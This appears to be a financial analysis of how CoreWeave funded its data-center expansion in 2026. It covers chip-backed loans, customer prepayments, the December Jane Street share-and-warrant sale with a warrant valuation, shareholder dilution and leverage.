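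Small changes in definition move such estimates by tens of billions of dollars. The Visible Alpha total falls to $53 billion if it stops at the end of 2027, but rises to $64 billion if it also includes the principal due that year. CoreWeave had covered $17.9 billion of the $64 billion by the end of September 2026, leaving about $46 billion to cover over the following 15 months. Advance payments from customers count as cash from operations, so an analyst who expects customers to pay early will forecast a smaller gap for the same amount of building.

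CoreWeave's longer-term target, to have 8 gigawatts of power in use by the end of 2030, is far more expensive. It expects to have just over 1.85 gigawatts in use at the end of 2026, about 1 gigawatt more than a year earlier. If each further gigawatt cost as much as CoreWeave's 2026 spending, the remaining roughly 6 gigawatts would cost more than $200 billion. This estimate is crude because some of the 2026 spending pays for sites that open later.

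### McBee's interview about insurers

McBee told the Financial Times in October that he hoped to borrow more from insurers. Life insurers collect premiums decades before they pay many of the claims, so long loans with steady payments suit them. They mostly buy investment-grade debt, partly because regulators make them hold more capital against riskier investments. McBee therefore wants investment-grade ratings for more of the chip loans and eventually for CoreWeave itself, according to 金融界's *险资成 AI 算力新金主* (2026).

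Insurers already lend to CoreWeave. Blackstone's credit and insurance business was the lead investor in DDTL 4.0, the March loan that relies on Meta's contracts, and other insurance investors took part, CoreWeave said at the time. It is harder to interest them in loans that rely on AI labs with weaker credit. McBee acknowledged that insurers could not yet buy those loans, but thought the labs' coming stock market listings would help (金融界's *CoreWeave瞄准保险巨量资金，筹措AI算力扩建资本* (2026)).

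McBee compared the loans to the financing of a power plant, whose owner sells the output in advance and borrows against the contracts. The comparison is fair while a contract lasts. When it ends, a power plant usually has decades of life left, but CoreWeave's chips may have only a year or so. A power plant's lenders therefore have more time to recover from the loss of a customer.

He also said that about 20 cents of each dollar of revenue reaches the parent company after the subsidiaries pay running costs, interest and principal. CoreWeave expects revenue to be running at $20 billion to $21 billion a year by the end of 2026, so the parent would get around $4 billion. Interest on the parent's own bonds, supplier finance and credit line would take roughly $1.8 billion, leaving a little over $2 billion. The parent must repay $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion of principal in 2027, so it would have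 nothing left for new equipment.

Jordan Chalfin of the credit research firm CreditSights called CoreWeave "very creative" in raising money, but he thought its borrowing costs might rise as rivals and the large cloud companies tried similar loans. He also pointed out that CoreWeave has signed data center leases that last longer than its customers' contracts, and asked why customers would renew if there were too much capacity.

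### The plan of November 10

CoreWeave presented a new financing plan with its third-quarter results. Agrawal told analysts that "at current yields" the parent company did not plan to sell more unsecured debt before 2028. Cape Fear Advisors showed that such debt was the company's main source of new money in the first nine months of 2026. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars, with debt net of repayments.

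| Source, January to September 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unsecured bonds and convertible notes | 14.5 |
| Chip loans to subsidiaries | 8.0 |
| Supplier finance and other debt | 3.4 |
| Customers' advance payments | 3.5 |
| New shares | 3.0 |

So CoreWeave now has little choice but to do without bonds, which provided about 45% of the total, because at a yield of 16% they would cost almost as much as the equipment earns. It ruled them out only "at current yields", so it could sell bonds again if yields fall.

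Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reported that Agrawal projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt through 2027. If all of it is secured, the new lenders will have first claim on some of the parent's assets, which would leave less for existing bondholders in a default.

Chip loans would continue to pay for most equipment. CoreWeave said they could finance 70% to 100% of the cost, but its most recent one at the time, DDTL 5.5, covers at most 70%, so the parent has to fund the other 30%. Intrator also expected help from hardware partners such as Nvidia, according to Wheatley (2026) in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. Suppliers already let CoreWeave pay over time. This financing cost about 10% a year in March, and most of it is the parent's debt. When Nvidia invested $2 billion in January,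 the two companies also planned to use Nvidia's financial strength to obtain land, power and buildings faster, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA*.

CoreWeave expects to make an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028, so it has to pay for its expansion through at least another year of losses.

#### Customers who pay in advance

The largest new part of the plan was about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits that CoreWeave expected to collect from signed contracts within three months. Customers had paid at least part of the contract's value in advance on 70% of its deals in 2026, and in some cases all of it. CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% a year on its debt, so prepayments are cheaper than borrowing unless it gives customers a large discount for them.

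The earlier example of a $1 billion chip purchase also shows the drawback. In that example CoreWeave borrows $900 million at 8% and the customer pays $400 million a year for five years. Suppose the customer instead pays the first year's $400 million at signing, with no discount. CoreWeave then borrows only $500 million, and its interest over the five years falls from $216 million to $120 million. The $96 million saving more than doubles its profit on the deal.

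But the customer then pays nothing in the first year of service, when CoreWeave still needs $280 million from elsewhere to cover $140 million in running costs, $40 million in interest and $100 million in principal. A company growing as fast as CoreWeave can use the next customer's prepayment, and would notice the problem only when new contracts slowed down.

More than $3 billion of the $9 billion relates to equipment that is already running. For that part, customers are paying sooner, so CoreWeave will collect less from them later. The company hasn't disclosed whether customers received lower prices in return.

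#### Reactions to the plan

The shares rose more than 5% in late trading on the day of the announcement, the start of their short-lived 18% gain. Adjusted operating income was $379 million, well above the forecast of $200 million to $260 million, as prices for older chips rose 30% to 50% from the second quarter.

Global Data Center Hub was more cautious about the raised forecasts. CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast for the year but not the amount of power it expected to have in use, so the improvement came from prices and the mix of contracts. High prices during a shortage may not last until the debt is repaid. Dina quoted an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" even after the results. The new plan changes who provides the money, but CoreWeave still has to put up far more cash than its operations generate.

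### The $9.5 billion of December 7

On December 7, CoreWeave announced "more than $9.5 billion" of new capital, separate from the $9 billion of prepayments in the November plan. Cape Fear Advisors divided the new capital into four parts, using the company's release, prospectus and investor presentation.

| Source | $ millions | What CoreWeave gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| DDTL 4.5 | 4,347 | Interest and principal, from Meta's payments |
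| Units sold to Jane Street | 3,000 | Shares and warrants |
| Shares sold at market prices | about 650 | Shares |
| Prepayment from an unnamed new customer | over 1,500 | Future computing service |

CoreWeave said it now had all the parent-level funding it needed to deliver its existing backlog through the end of 2027. Any further funding it raised at that level in 2027 would mainly pay for growth, according to 钛媒体's *CoreWeave称已落实2027年底前积压订单所需融资*. With this new prepayment, it expected customers to pay more than $10.5 billion in advance.

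#### The second loan on a Meta contract

DDTL 4.5 will pay for chips at a site in Dalton, Georgia. It lasts six years and attracted orders of more than $8 billion, almost twice its size, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Strong demand doesn't necessarily mean a low interest rate. CoreWeave also described August's DDTL 5.5 as heavily oversubscribed, and that loan has a margin of 5.5 percentage points over SOFR.

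The margin on DDTL 4.5 is lower, but it is still 0.75 points higher than on March's Meta loan. The difference will cost CoreWeave about $33 million a year. Lenders also paid 98.75 cents for each dollar CoreWeave will owe, a discount of $54 million.

Lenders will provide all the money when the loan closes, even though it is called a "delayed draw" loan. CoreWeave will get part of it immediately, and the rest will go into escrow, an account that releases money only when certain conditions are met. This protects CoreWeave if credit markets get worse while it builds, because the lenders will have already paid. CoreWeave will probably pay extra interest as a result, since cash in escrow seldom earns as much as a loan costs.

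#### Jane Street's two roles

Jane Street had already bought $1 billion of new CoreWeave stock in April, at $109 a share. At the same time it signed a $6 billion contract for computing power, which trading firms use to run the programs that decide their trades. Jane Street said the December purchase reflected its confidence that CoreWeave could support its growing needs. The August loan reportedly relies in part on Jane Street's contract, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

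Jane Street will have put $4 billion into a supplier to which it has committed $6 billion. It has a good reason to want CoreWeave's data centers finished even if the shares do badly, so its purchase is weaker evidence that the stock is cheap. The same was true of Nvidia, which sells CoreWeave its chips. CoreWeave has sold a large block of stock to a single investor three times in 2026, each time to a supplier or a customer.

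### What a $60 unit is worth

Jane Street agreed to buy 50 million units at $60 each. Every unit contains a share, or the equivalent of one, and a warrant, which is a right to buy another share from CoreWeave at $95 until December 19, 2031. The offering consists of 7 million ordinary Class A shares and 43 million "pre-funded" warrants, according to 钛媒体's *Jane Street拟购入CoreWeave发行的30亿美元股权及认股权证*.

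A pre-funded warrant is in effect a share the buyer has paid for, except for a remaining $0.000005, but not yet collected. The warrants let Jane Street invest the full $3 billion while staying under the offering's ownership limit of 9.90%. Jane Street had already reported holding 27.6 million shares, and another 50 million would have taken it over that limit.

CoreWeave's shares closed at $47.94 on December 4, the last trading day before the announcement. The $60 price is 25% higher, which the company called a premium, but it covers both a share and a warrant. The premium on the share alone therefore depends on what the warrant is worth.

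Cape Fear Advisors valued it with a standard option formula, which uses the share price, the $95 exercise price, the time left, interest rates and volatility, a measure of how much the price moves. At 80% volatility, equivalent to moves of about 5% on a typical day, and an interest rate of about 4%, the calculation works out as follows:

value of the shares a holder might receive − cost of paying $95 for them = $35.24 − $9.46 = $25.78

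Both amounts are averages, in today's money, over all the prices the stock might reach. Under these assumptions, the stock has only about a 12% chance of ending above $95, but its average price in those cases would be around $350. Most of the warrant's value therefore comes from a small chance of a very large gain.

| Volatility | Value of the warrant | Price left for the share | Compared with $47.94 | Value of the whole unit |
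|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $18.14 | $41.86 | 13% below | $66.08 |
| 80% | $25.78 | $34.22 | 29% below | $73.72 |
| 100% | $32.15 | $27.85 | 42% below | $80.09 |

The premium disappears at volatility above about 46%. The prospectus allocated a "nominal" amount of the $60 to the warrant, but under its tax section, buyers must divide the price according to fair market value.

The lower estimates are more convincing. A stock that has fallen by 10% or more on several recent days may be less volatile over five years, and CoreWeave has no plans to list the warrants on an exchange, so Jane Street may have trouble selling them. Even assuming 60% volatility, Jane Street paid about $6 less than each unit was worth, or $300 million in total. Buyers of such a large block usually get a discount, and CoreWeave might have had to offer one even without the warrants, but describing the price as "a 25% premium"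 still misleads shareholders.

Raising $3 billion through an ordinary share sale at $47.94 would have taken almost 63 million shares. With the units, Jane Street gets 50 million, and more only if it uses the warrants. Existing shareholders are better off with the units if the stock is below about $127 when the warrants expire, and worse off if it is higher.

In September, CoreWeave bought $566.2 million of capped calls to protect shareholders against dilution. Three months later it sold 50 million warrants, which partly undo that protection because they can dilute shareholders at any share price above $95. At $150 a share, Jane Street would gain $2.75 billion on the warrants.

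### Dilution and the founders' price

CoreWeave had about 551 million shares before the December deals. If it sold its $650 million of stock at an average of $50 a share, it added 13 million shares. The table shows how the stake of an investor who owned 1% and bought no more shares changes.

| | Total shares, millions | Investor's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sales | 551 | 1.00% |
| After the sales at market prices | 564 | 0.98% |
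| After Jane Street's 50 million shares | 614 | 0.90% |
| If Jane Street also uses every $95 warrant | 664 | 0.83% |

In the last case, CoreWeave would receive another $4.75 billion. Shareholders could be diluted further if its convertible notes are converted into stock. CoreWeave may also have more shares to sell under its program for selling stock at market prices, which allows up to 35 million shares.

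Like other shareholders, the founders own a smaller part of the company after these sales, but they sold much of their stock on better terms than CoreWeave did. They received about $102 a share on average, while the company received $60 for a share and a warrant together. At the founders' average price, CoreWeave could have raised its $3 billion by selling about 29 million shares and no warrants.

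CoreWeave sold stock at $87.20 and $109 earlier in the year and could have sold more then if its directors had wanted to, so the founders didn't necessarily take money that the company could have had. It relied mainly on bonds and convertible notes until the bond market became too expensive, and then had to sell stock at a much lower price. That choice hurt shareholders who kept their shares, as well as the earlier buyers. At the December 4 close, the shares Jane Street bought in April had lost 56% of their value.

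CoreWeave's stock was down more than 10% before trading opened on December 7, but the loss narrowed to 2% after the announcement (金融界's *Jane Street再向CoreWeave(CRWV.US)注资30亿美元 助力明年底前订单交付* (2026)). In early trading it was down 5.5%, at $45.31 (dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026)). CoreWeave will receive about $2.97 billion after the underwriters' fee (钛媒体's *CoreWeave拟以每股60美元组合价格发行股票及认股权证，计划募资约30亿美元*).

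### What remains to be raised

The analysts' forecasts and the principal due in 2027 came to about $46 billion for the 15 months from October 2026. CoreWeave has so far identified enough money to cover about three-fifths of that.

| Source | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Cash at the end of September | 4.1 |
| Prepayments and deposits it expects | 10.5 |
| Undrawn amounts on earlier chip loans | 5.3 |
| DDTL 4.5 | 4.3 |
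| New shares and units | 3.6 |
| Total | 27.8 |

CoreWeave still has to raise about $18 billion. If the parent company borrows the full $5 billion Agrawal allowed for, $13 billion or more has to come from new chip loans, supplier finance and further prepayments. CoreWeave borrowed a net $10.9 billion on its newer chip loans in the first nine months of 2026, so it could raise that amount if lenders stay willing. The $18 billion estimate could be too low, because CoreWeave can't spend all its cash, or too high if analysts had already assumed some of the prepayments.

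CoreWeave can have a gap of this size and still claim to have met its needs through 2027, because the claim covers only the parent's share of the cost of existing orders and assumes that subsidiaries will keep finding lenders for the rest.

### The effect on leverage

Gross leverage, the ratio of total debt to a year's adjusted EBITDA, was about 5.5 in September, based on third-quarter earnings multiplied by four. DDTL 4.5 will raise it to 6.0 once the loan closes, before the chips bring in any money. Holding the money in escrow doesn't lower the ratio, because gross leverage ignores cash. September's debt plus this loan is 6.7 times the earnings expected for all of 2026, already above the 6.3 that investors worried about in October.

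New shares and units add no debt, so they leave the leverage ratio unchanged unless CoreWeave uses the money to repay lenders. If it used all the proceeds from the units for repayment, the ratio would fall from 5.5 to 5.1.

Customer prepayments make CoreWeave's leverage look lower than it is. They normally don't count as debt, although CoreWeave owes the customer a service and may have to return the money if the customer gains the right to cancel. When CoreWeave delivers the service, the prepayment becomes revenue and adds to adjusted EBITDA, which lowers the ratio of debt to adjusted EBITDA. But the company has probably already spent the cash, so it can't use those earnings to repay debt.

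Raising equity may also lead to more debt. If lenders provide 70% of the cost of new equipment, the $3.6 billion from new shares and units would cover the parent's 30% of about $12 billion of equipment. The subsidiaries would borrow the other $8.5 billion. Until the chips were working, that debt would add a full point to leverage, based on the third quarter's rate of earnings.
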